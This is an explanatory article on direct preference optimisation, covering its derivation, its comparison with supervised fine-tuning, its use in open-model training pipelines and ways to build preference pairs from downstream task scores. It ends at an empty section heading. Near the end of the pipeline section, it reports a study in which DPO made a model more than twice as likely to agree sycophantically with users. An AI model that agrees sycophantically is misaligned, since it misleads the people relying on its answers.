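# Direct preference optimisation for training text generators on downstream task results

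## Why train a text generator on results instead of reference texts?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of texts that respond to the same input, one of which is marked as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization*, mainly with people's judgements in mind, but the marks do not have to come from people. A search query can be marked as better because it found the right page, or a worked solution because it ended in the correct answer. DPO then trains the model towards texts that got results. Supervised fine-tuning, which is older and simpler, trains the model to reproduce texts that somebody has already written.

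### What supervised fine-tuning does

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. It builds them out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given an input and whatever it has written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text $y$ in response to an input $x$ is the product of these token probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

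Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers use the logarithm of the probability, called the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum. If the three tokens of a short text have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the text has a probability of 0.01 and a log-probability of about −4.6. A log-probability closer to zero means the text is more likely.

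A model fresh from training on web text has a distribution that resembles web text, which is often not what a developer wants. Ask it for the capital of France, as Lambert (2026) illustrates in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and it may simply carry on with more questions about capitals. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this with a set of inputs and one target text for each. It adjusts the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of the target $y^*$, or, what comes to the same thing, to lower the loss

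$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

The sum in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss covers only the tokens of the response, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) gives an equivalent description of SFT, in which training pulls the model at every position towards a distribution that gives probability 1 to the token the annotator used. Every other token gets probability 0, whether it is a good synonym or a factual error.

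### An invented example

Suppose a user has been asking a search assistant about the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which collapsed in 1940, and then types "what did they do differently the second time?" The question doesn't name the bridge, so before the search, a language model rewrites it as a query that makes sense without the earlier conversation.

In a made-up example, an annotator supplies the rewrite "What did engineers do differently when they rebuilt the Tacoma Narrows Bridge?" for training. It is clear English, but the passage with the answer ranks 14th in the results. "Tacoma Narrows replacement bridge 1950 stiffening truss deck design changes" is ugly, but it shares more words with the passage, which then ranks 2nd. "When did the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse a second time?" is a misreading and does not retrieve the passage.

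To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the model can write only these three texts, with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The last column of the table shows the average reciprocal rank, where a query scores 1 divided by the position of the right passage, or 0 if the passage is missing.

| State of the model | Human rewrite (rank 14) | Keyword rewrite (rank 2) | Misreading (not found) | SFT loss | Average reciprocal rank |
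|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Shift to the keyword rewrite | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.27 |
| Shift to the misreading | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.17 |
| SFT carried to its end | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

The two shifts have the same SFT loss, although one helps the search and the other harms it. The loss depends only on the probability of the annotator's text, so it penalises a useful departure from that text as much as a harmful one. Perfect imitation even makes the search worse than it was at the start, because the model no longer produces a keyword rewrite that it used to produce three times in ten. Training on results would instead move probability from the rank-14 wording to the rank-2 wording.

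The toy case exaggerates somewhat. A real model spreads its probability over an enormous number of texts and uses the same parameters for all of them, so making one text more likely usually makes similar texts more likely too.

### How good are the references?

How much this matters depends on how many other texts would also have worked, and on whether the annotator's text was the best of them. On the first point, *ProFit* (2026) describes language as "one-to-many" because different wordings can carry the same intent. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) state as a proposition in *TMS* that SFT on a single reference gives no positive signal to any other valid output, but they add that this does not force the model to abandon the alternatives.

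Their experiment suggests that it often does so anyway. They used SFT to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on worked solutions to competition mathematics problems. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 48.1% to 62.4%, but the entropy of its answers, a measure of how much they vary over repeated attempts, fell from 2.45 to 0.85. Reinforcement learning, which samples the model's own attempts and rewards the good ones, reached 63.5% accuracy with a higher entropy of 1.35.

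The same experiment also shows that the loss SFT minimises can rise while accuracy on the task improves. Between training steps 1,000 and 5,000, the loss on reference solutions that the model had not seen more than doubled, from 0.44 to 0.98, while accuracy on the mathematics rose from 56.5% to 62.4%. The loss was therefore a poor guide to performance on the task the model was being trained for. Its rise was not entirely misleading, though, since the score on an unrelated set of science questions fell from 52.3% to 45.2% over the same steps.

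In query rewriting, annotators write reference texts for a purpose other than retrieval. They are usually instructed to make the question clear to a person outside the conversation, as Wu, Luan and colleagues (2021) point out in *CONQRR*. In one real example from that paper, the right passage ranked 17th with the human rewrite and 2nd with one from a rewriter trained on search results. *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (Coelho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also describes human rewrites as made for readability, not retrieval.

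In translation, the references serve the same purpose as the model's output, but they can still fall short. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) compared professional-grade human translations with the output of ALMA-13B-LoRA, a mid-sized translation model, using two automatic metrics that need no reference text. For translation into English, one metric scored the model's version higher in 73% of cases and the other in 60%. For translation out of English, the figures were only 42% and 35%, so the human version usually scored higher. Xu and colleagues conclude that imitating references caps a model at the quality of those references. That is a little strong as a general rule, but the loss does reward matching the references rather than improving on them.

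Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that the SFT loss does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. It also trains the model to copy the poor examples in its training set along with the good ones. The team trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on people's choices between summaries, and readers preferred its summaries to the original human ones 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times that size, trained by SFT on the human summaries, 43% of the time. Some of the advantage came from length, because the models trained on preferences wrote longer summaries. With length held equal, readers still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on preferences to the human ones about 65% of the time.

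These problems don't rule out SFT. In the bridge example, a developer could solve most of the problem by fine-tuning on the rank-2 wording instead of the annotator's rewrite. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) argues more broadly that better data alone can close much of the gap that other researchers blame on the loss function. But SFT on winners leaves out the losing texts. Xu and colleagues observe that it therefore gives the model no practice in rejecting a text that is nearly right, and such a text is often the most instructive comparison. A preference pair keeps both texts, so the model can learn from subtle differences between them, as *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics* (2024) notes for translation.

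### Training on results

The *generator* is the language model that learns to write the text. The *evaluator* is whatever scores the generator's texts for training, which may be a program, a metric, a search engine with a marked passage, a simulated user or another model acting as judge. The *reward* is the number obtained from the evaluator's verdict, such as the reciprocal rank in the bridge example. SFT is based on the probability the generator assigns to a given text, while training on results is based on the average reward the generator's own texts receive. *Ask Optimal Questions* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applies this view to search and defines the best query as the one that makes the retrieved passages score highest.

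Training on results is harder than training on reference texts. The SFT loss is a smooth function of the model's parameters, so its gradient gives the direction in which to adjust them. A written query consists of discrete tokens, so the rank it produces cannot be differentiated with respect to the parameters in the same way. Training therefore has to use sampled texts and their scores to shift probability towards the texts that did well.

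It also needs a restraint, because a generator that chases reward alone may drift a long way from sensible language. The usual restraint is a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the generator as it stood before this stage of training. (It has nothing to do with reference texts.) The distance between the two is the *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

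The KL divergence measures how much more likely the trained model's texts are under the trained model than under the reference model, averaged over those texts on a log scale. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. In the bridge example, raising the probability of the keyword rewrite from 0.3 to 0.5 by taking it from the human rewrite gives a KL divergence of 0.10, while putting all the probability on the keyword rewrite gives 1.20.

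A common objective is the average reward minus *beta* times the KL divergence, where beta is a number that the developer picks. With beta at 0.1, shifting completely to the keyword rewrite scores 0.38, against 0.26 for the modest shift and 0.19 for not changing. With beta at 0.5, the modest shift scores 0.22 and the complete shift −0.10, so the generator does better to stay near its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the generator producing the kinds of text on which the reward is accurate, and stops the output from collapsing into a single high-scoring answer.

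Before DPO, the standard way to train on preferences was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a reward model to people's choices between pairs of texts. It then samples new texts from the generator, scores them with the reward model and uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm to raise the score minus the KL penalty. DPO has the same objective but trains the generator directly on the pairs, with a classification loss and no separate reward model.

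### The score and the goal

The *true goal* is what the developers want the text to achieve. In the bridge example, they want the user to find out what the engineers changed. The evaluator measures something narrower, the rank of one marked passage. Another passage might answer the question just as well, but ranking it highly would not improve the score. The marked passage may also be the wrong one. Wu and colleagues chose the passage for training by its word overlap with the next answer in the conversation, which is a reasonable shortcut but still a guess.

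Different evaluators can disagree widely about the same texts. Xu and colleagues used two metrics to compare GPT-4's translations into English with human references. GPT-4's translation scored higher 79% of the time on one metric and 54% on the other, although both metrics were among those that agree best with human judgement. A developer who trained against the first metric would think the result was better than one who trained against the second, but neither percentage directly measures the quality of the translations.

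Using human judges does not remove the difficulty. In an earlier summarisation project, hired labellers rated the summaries highly, but the project's own researchers thought them fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues, who set out to improve on that project, trained their labellers carefully and got them to agree with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). These labellers were much better evaluators, but their judgements were still a stand-in for what readers in general would want. Lambert likewise says that reward model scores in general are at best correlated with how useful a model turns out to be.

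With SFT, a flawed reference does limited damage because the model mostly learns to write like its annotators. Training on results moves the generator towards whatever the evaluator scores highly, and only the KL penalty limits this. A query that puts the marked passage at rank 1 gets the full reward even if the user learns nothing from the passage.

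## How does DPO turn a pair of texts into an update?

RLHF gradually approaches the best trade-off between reward and KL penalty by sampling texts and scoring them. Rafailov and colleagues instead took an exact formula for the generator that achieves this trade-off and solved it for the reward. Nobody can compute one of the quantities in the formula, but it cancels out when two texts for the same input are compared. This leaves a loss that a developer can minimise by ordinary gradient descent, as with SFT.

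### The best generator for a known reward

Suppose we already know the reward $r(y)$ of every text $y$ that could answer an input $x$. (To keep the formulas short, we leave out $x$ and write $\pi(y)$ for $\pi(y \mid x)$.) We want the generator $\pi$ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the texts that the generator writes. The KL divergence is an average over the same texts, so both terms fit inside one average:

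$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The distribution that maximises it has a closed form, which researchers knew before DPO:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the probability that the reference model gives each text by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. It then divides each product by $Z$, the sum of all these products, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Each input has its own $Z$.

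To see why no other distribution does better, solve the formula for $r$ and put the result back into the objective. The objective then equals

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every generator. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical.

In the bridge example, the human rewrite, the keyword rewrite and the misreading start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and have rewards of 1/14, 1/2 and 0. With beta at 0.5, multiplying each starting probability by exp(reward/beta) gives 0.577, 0.815 and 0.2. Their sum, $Z$, is 1.592, so the best generator has probabilities of 0.36, 0.51 and 0.13. With beta at 0.1, the keyword rewrite gets a probability of 0.97.

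$Z$ is easy to compute when there are only three possible texts. But a generator with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write $10^{100}$ different texts of just 20 tokens, and $Z$ is a sum over all of them, so the formula describes the best generator but gives no practical way to build it.

### The reward as a log-ratio

The next step is to take the logarithm of both sides and rearrange:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

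Rearranging the formula gives a text's reward as a log-ratio term plus a constant. The log-ratio term measures how much more likely the best generator makes the text than the reference model did, and the constant is the same for every response to that input. In the bridge example with beta at 0.5, the constant is 0.233. The keyword rewrite has a log-ratio term of 0.267, so its reward is 0.5. The human rewrite has a log-ratio term of −0.161, so its reward is 1/14, or about 0.07.

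The log-ratio term can be computed for any model, including one that is still in training. For a trained model $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters, it is called the *implicit reward*:

$$\hat{r}_\theta(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

It is positive if training has made the text more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.

### From rewards to a loss on pairs

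A preference pair contains no rewards, only a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. The link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that one text beats another as

$$p(y_w \succ y_l) = \frac{e^{r(y_w)}}{e^{r(y_w)} + e^{r(y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two texts with equal rewards each win half the time. A text whose reward is 1 higher than the other's wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is 2 higher wins 88%. RLHF normally fits its reward model with the same equation.

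The probability of the observed choice depends only on the difference between the two texts' rewards. When we substitute the log-ratio form for each reward, the $\beta \log Z$ terms cancel, leaving only quantities that we can compute with a language model.

Finally, Rafailov and colleagues replaced the unknown best generator with the model in training and looked for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of their probability, averaged over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs:

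$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is the loss of a classifier that predicts which of two texts won. The classifier compares the texts' implicit rewards, so fitting it also trains the generator.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that dropping $Z$ loses nothing in principle. Two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the input lead to the same choices between texts and to the same best generator, so comparisons can't distinguish them, and finding the best generator doesn't require it. Every family of such reward functions has exactly one member that is a pure log-ratio, provided the reference model gives every text some probability. The proof assumes an ideal generator that can take on any distribution, and choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model. A finite network trained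 on a finite set of pairs may not reach the same result.

### The gradient, compared with SFT

The gradient of the loss shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(y_l) - \hat{r}_\theta(y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

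Gradient descent moves against this gradient, so it pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down. The weight lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the implicit reward puts the loser far ahead of the winner, and close to 0 when the pair is already firmly in the right order. (An appendix to the 2023 paper prints the two rewards inside the weight the wrong way round. The main text has them right, as does Lambert.)

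The SFT gradient for a target text $y^*$ is simply

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*)$$

SFT raises the probability of a target text without lowering that of a rejected one. It also doesn't weight the update by a comparison between texts, so it keeps raising the target's probability even if the model already assigns it a higher probability than every bad alternative.

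Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate if training raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's without this weight. This is probably because a log-probability has no lower limit, so unweighted training can keep lowering the loser's indefinitely. The DPO weight shrinks as the winner's implicit reward rises relative to the loser's, which weakens the update.

The comparison also affects which tokens drive the update. If both texts begin with the same words, the log-probabilities of those words cancel, and only the tokens from the first difference onward contribute to the update. DPO has a single preference label for everything after that point. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that one mistake in a long chain of reasoning therefore counts against the entire text, including the correct steps.

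### One pair in numbers

In an example with beta at 0.1, the reference model gives the winner of a pair a log-probability of −42 and the loser −40, so the loser is about seven times as likely under that model. Training starts from the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero at first. The first row of the table shows this starting point, and the other rows show where training might take the model.

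| State of the trained model | Log-probability, winner | Log-probability, loser | Implicit reward, winner | Implicit reward, loser | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −42 | −40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| Moved the wrong way | −45 | −38 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| After training | −38 | −46 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| After much more training | −36 | −54 | 0.6 | −1.4 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.119 |

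The margin is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. At the start of training it is zero, so the implied classifier gives each text an even chance of being the winner. The loss is then $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693, for every pair in the dataset.

After training, the winner's log-probability has risen by 4 and the loser's has fallen by 6. The margin is $0.1 \times (4 + 6) = 1.0$, which corresponds to a 73% chance that the winner wins. The loss is $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$. The weight has dropped to 0.269, so a step on this pair is now roughly half its original size. The winner is already about 55 times as likely as before, and the loser about 400 times less likely.

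The margin measures change from the reference model, not which text the generator is more likely to write. If training moved the winner's log-probability to −41.5 and the loser's to −40.5, the margin would be positive, at 0.1, but the loser would still be more likely. The loss also depends only on the size of the margin, not on how each log-probability changed. Log-probabilities of −44 for the winner and −52 for the loser give the same loss of 0.313, even though the winner has become less likely, which does happen in practice.

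### What beta does

Beta, which set the penalty for moving away from the reference model, scales the log-ratios inside the loss. A larger beta keeps the generator closer to its starting point because the updates from a pair fade after a smaller change in the gap between the two log-probabilities. To reach a margin of 1.0, that gap has to change by 10 when beta is 0.1, but only by 2 when beta is 0.5. With beta at 0.5, the trained model in the third row of the table would have a margin of 5.0 and a weight of 0.007, so the updates from this pair would have faded much earlier.

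Rafailov and colleagues set beta to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries. More recent developers still use similar values. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, gives 0.1 for both model sizes. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) covers values from 0.05 to 2 in an experiment with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and treats the smaller ones as stronger preference pressure. That paper reports the reciprocals of these values under the name beta, so its larger betas mean less restraint.

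Lambert describes the KL trade-off in DPO as fixed in advance by beta, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts to the texts sampled during training. However, beta doesn't guarantee a particular distance from the reference model, because the loss contains log-ratios only for texts in the dataset and doesn't include the KL divergence over new texts from the generator. To find out how far the generator has moved, a developer must sample texts from it and measure the divergence.

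The learning rate and the number of training pairs also restrain the model. Lambert recalls that DPO caught on only after developers discovered that it needs surprisingly low learning rates. The original default was one millionth. The Allen Institute for AI also tuned the number of pairs for its fully open model family, *Olmo 3* (2025), because stopping early gave better results.

### Why a program can replace the human

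The loss for each pair depends on beta and on the log-probabilities of the two texts under the trained model and the reference model. The code that Rafailov and colleagues published has no input for a score, a reason or the labeller's identity. The update is the same whether a person preferred the winning text or a search engine found the right page with it. Any program that can rank two texts can therefore supply the labels.

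This simplicity also loses information about how much better one text did than the other. In the bridge example, the loss would treat a pair of rewrites ranked 2 and 14 exactly like a pair ranked 2 and 3. Lambert notes that some variants of DPO address this, for instance by requiring a larger margin for some pairs than for others. Programs also fit the Bradley–Terry model less well than people do, because the model assumes that the weaker text sometimes wins, and a program usually returns the same verdict every time.

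The loss has no input for the origin of the texts either, although their origin affects how well training works. In the standard procedure, the reference model generates both texts. If they come from elsewhere, the reference model may assign them very low probability, so Rafailov and colleagues recommend first running SFT on the winners to get a reference model that could plausibly have generated them.

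DPO also needs less memory than classic RLHF. Xiao and colleagues count two models in memory for DPO, compared with four for RLHF. A developer can avoid keeping the reference model in memory by computing its log-probabilities for the whole dataset beforehand and storing them.

### The experiments of 2023

In the first DPO experiment, a sentiment classifier supplied the labels. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, a small language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings and used the classifier to pick the winner in each of the six possible pairs. They then compared DPO with several other methods, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence from the reference model, beating even a version of PPO that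 had direct access to the classifier's scores.

For Reddit posts, the team used human choices between summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. SFT on only the winning summaries did not significantly improve on the starting model.

In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. When GPT-4 judged the same comparison, the method it rated higher depended on the prompt. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when the prompt specified a concise summary, but only 47% of the time when the prompt did not mention concision.

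The dialogue experiment trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on a public dataset of 170,000 conversations. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies beat the preferred replies in the dataset. It did about as well as sampling 128 replies and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. The team had no working PPO model for this task, so the experiment gives little evidence about how DPO compares with reinforcement learning.

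The models in these experiments had at most 6 billion parameters, and later comparisons have been less favourable to DPO. Lambert reviews several of them and puts DPO "a hair behind" reinforcement learning, though he thinks the data usually matters more than the choice of algorithm.

### DPO in the training pipelines of 2025 and 2026

After pretraining on web text, a model goes through several more stages, called post-training. DPO became a common post-training stage within a year of its publication. The open chat model Zephyr-β used it in October 2023, and Meta's Llama 3 Instruct and Nvidia's Nemotron 4 340B followed. By late 2024, the open Tülu 3 recipe had three stages: SFT on about a million examples, DPO on about a million pairs, and a short run of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with answers that a program could check.

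The balance has since shifted towards reinforcement learning. It made up most of the post-training of DeepSeek R1, the best-documented early reasoning model. In 2026, several developers each trained specialist models with reinforcement learning and then used them as teachers for one final model. Lambert's outlines of both recipes contain no DPO stage. Developers of the leading closed models do not publish their full recipes, so evidence of how much DPO is still used comes mainly from open models.

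In those reports, DPO often serves as a bridge between SFT and reinforcement learning. The Olmo 3 developers turned to it because imitation had stopped working. Further SFT on reasoning texts from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, made their own model worse. They then paired the same kind of text with a response from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B and trained on the pairs with DPO. The results for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model were mostly good, but uneven:

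| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |

Nearly all of the gain in programming came from DPO, whereas the gain in following instructions came entirely from reinforcement learning.

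*Thomson* (2026) describes a pipeline that drops the separate SFT stage. Two rounds of DPO, one on broad preferences and one on agentic research tasks, prepare the model for reinforcement learning. The stated reason is that pairs can teach things such as output format more efficiently than trial and error.

DPO can also be the last stage of training. In the smaller Apertus 1.5 model, it follows reinforcement learning and is meant to improve general qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes small models from the French company Mistral. Their instruction-following versions finish training with DPO, directly after SFT. Both projects use an online variant, in which the model being trained keeps writing new texts for the pairs.

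A DPO recipe that works for one model can fail on another. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) applied DPO with the Olmo 3 pairs to a model from the chip maker AMD that sends each token through a few of its 64 specialised subnetworks, or experts. The DPO loss converged normally, but the model scored worse on downstream tests than it had before DPO. The team suspected a mechanism that spreads tokens evenly among the experts, which they had set up for the higher learning rates of earlier stages. With the mechanism on, 54% of tokens went to a different top expert than in the SFT model, compared with 5% when it was off. After they switched it off, DPO improved the responses without harming the model's reasoning.

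The Olmo 3 pairs also show that DPO can work when nobody has checked whether the winner is correct or the loser wrong. Their labels record only which model wrote each text. Training on such pairs can also change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model became more than twice as likely to agree with users sycophantically after DPO, and that reinforcement learning did not remove this tendency. Training only on pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged led to less sycophancy than training only on pairs labelled by which model wrote them.

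## How are preference pairs built from downstream results?

DPO needs only a winner and a loser, so any downstream task that yields a score can supply its training data. The basic procedure is short:

1. Sample several texts for the same input from the generator.
2. Run the downstream task with each text.
3. Score each result.
4. Choose a high-scoring text as the winner and a low-scoring one as the loser.
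5. Discard pairs with equal or nearly equal scores.
6. Repeat this for every input, then train on the pairs with DPO.

In the bridge example, suppose the generator writes six versions of the query. Two keyword rewrites put the right passage at rank 2, two other rewrites put it at ranks 5 and 14, and two misreadings don't retrieve it. The reciprocal ranks are 0.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.07, 0 and 0. The six queries form 15 pairs, two of which are ties. Requiring a gap of at least 0.1 removes two more, which pair the rewrite at rank 14 with each misreading. The developer can train on all 11 remaining pairs or on a selection, such as one keyword rewrite against one misreading.

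*Adaptive Query Rewriting* (2024) applies this method to real conversational search. It scores three rewrites of each question by how probable the conversation's actual answer is given the passages each rewrite retrieves. This scoring requires no human labels for the rewrites or passages. A pair of rewrites is kept only if their scores differ by more than a threshold.

### What can the score get wrong?

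Downstream scores come from six main kinds of evaluator, which tend to fail in different ways.

| Source of the score | Example | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check | The answer matches, the unit tests pass, or a database query returns the right rows | Faulty reasoning can reach the right answer, and a correct answer in an unexpected form can fail |
| System that uses the text | A reader model answers correctly from the retrieved passages | The system may succeed without the text's help, or fail despite it |
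| Comparison with a reference | Word overlap with a human translation | A good text that differs from the reference scores badly |
| Simulated user | A model plays a student or a customer | The simulation may be easier to teach or please than a person |
| Judge model | A rating from 1 to 10 | Length and formatting can sway the rating |
| Recorded human behaviour | Clicks or purchases | People click for many reasons, and only on what the site has shown them |

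Exact checks are usually the most reliable, but a dataset of "verified" answers may still contain some judgement calls. For example, a program had checked most of the mathematics solutions that Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used in *Decomposing the Delta*, but a language model had checked the rest.

In search, comparing rewrites requires a marked passage. *References Indeed Matter?* (2025) replaces human-marked passages with automatically chosen ones and ranks rewrites by a combination of three retrieval metrics. Combining the metrics evens out their individual quirks but can't correct for a wrongly chosen passage. *RaFe* (2024) avoids references by using a reranker, a model that scores how relevant each retrieved document is. It counts a rewrite as good if its score is above the average for the whole training set, and as bad if it is below. Because this threshold is the same for all questions,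 every rewrite of an easy question may count as good and every rewrite of a hard one as bad.

Open-ended writing may have no sensible reference text. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale*, trained models to rewrite people's explanations of bad events in a less self-blaming way. Many different rewrites would be acceptable, so the usual word-overlap metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, are poor measures of quality. The team instead had a language model rate several candidates on four qualities, and paired the best with the worst. However, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* that such judges are swayed by factors including length, formatting and similarity between the judge and the generator.

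Random errors in the score do less harm than systematic ones. Random errors that reverse labels in opposite directions partly cancel out over thousands of pairs. If a judge consistently scores long answers too highly, its errors all go in the same direction, and the generator learns that bias more thoroughly with more data.

### Which texts should form a pair?

The simplest rule pairs the best text with the worst. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese language models, describes a typical version. The developers sampled four responses to each prompt, had a judge model rate them from 1 to 10, and paired the highest-rated with the lowest-rated. When several responses tied for the lowest score, they kept up to two of them as rejected responses. They also dropped pairs in which one text was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep the generator from learning to match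 a preferred length instead of improving quality.

This rule stops working well when there are many samples. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, raised the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200 and found that best-against-worst pairs did not steadily improve the trained models and often made them worse. They then picked seven points in each prompt's distribution of scores, including the lowest and the highest, and trained a model on each of the 21 possible pairings. The most useful losers lay about two standard deviations below the mean. Pairing these with winners two standard deviations above the mean gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-corrected win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, which was about 3 points higher than with the conventional rule. The best-against-worst pairs had the lowest training loss, which suggests that the two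 responses in each pair were too easy to tell apart.

For practical use, the team recommends the highest-scoring of all the samples as the winner and the lowest-scoring of five random ones as the loser. The lowest of five is only a rough substitute for a text two standard deviations below the mean. If scores are normally distributed, it averages 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, while the lowest of 200 averages about 2.7 below. Using only five samples still avoids most of the rare, extreme failures.

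A pass-or-fail check gives all correct texts the same score, so developers can pair a random correct text with a random incorrect one. Lee and colleagues tested how much these labels matter. They used Nemotron-4B to generate solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems, then trained the larger Nemotron-8B on pairs of those solutions. With correct winners and incorrect losers, Nemotron-8B's accuracy on mathematics rose from about 71.1% to 73.0%. Every other combination raised it to at least 71.9%, including incorrect winners with correct losers.

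Reversed labels can't have taught the model to prefer correct answers. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning, though the base model was already good at mathematics and all the gains were small. An improvement after DPO doesn't prove that the outcome labels caused it. A developer needs a comparison run with reversed or shuffled labels to find out.

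Researchers also choose how many pairs to build from each input. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, had a model attempt each of 450 mathematics problems with eight strategies. They paired the best solution with each of the other seven and left out the 21 pairs among those seven, because ranking inferior strategies would distract from learning the best one. Training on these pairs, together with a second stage of training, raised the share of problems for which seven base models chose the best strategy from 35–46% to 68–78%.

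*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) treats choosing pairs as an experimental design problem. It proves upper and lower bounds on how far a DPO-trained generator falls short of the best possible one. The choice of pairs affects both bounds only through a matrix that measures how well the comparisons determine the relevant parameters. The proposed method therefore generates a large pool of texts and has people label only the most informative pairs. In experiments on film reviews and dialogue, it made better use of a given number of labels than common selection rules.

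The method assumes that texts are easy to obtain and comparisons are hard to obtain, but with downstream scores the reverse is often true. Each rewrite of the bridge query needs its own search, but once all six have scores, the 15 comparisons require no further searches.

### How large should the gap be?

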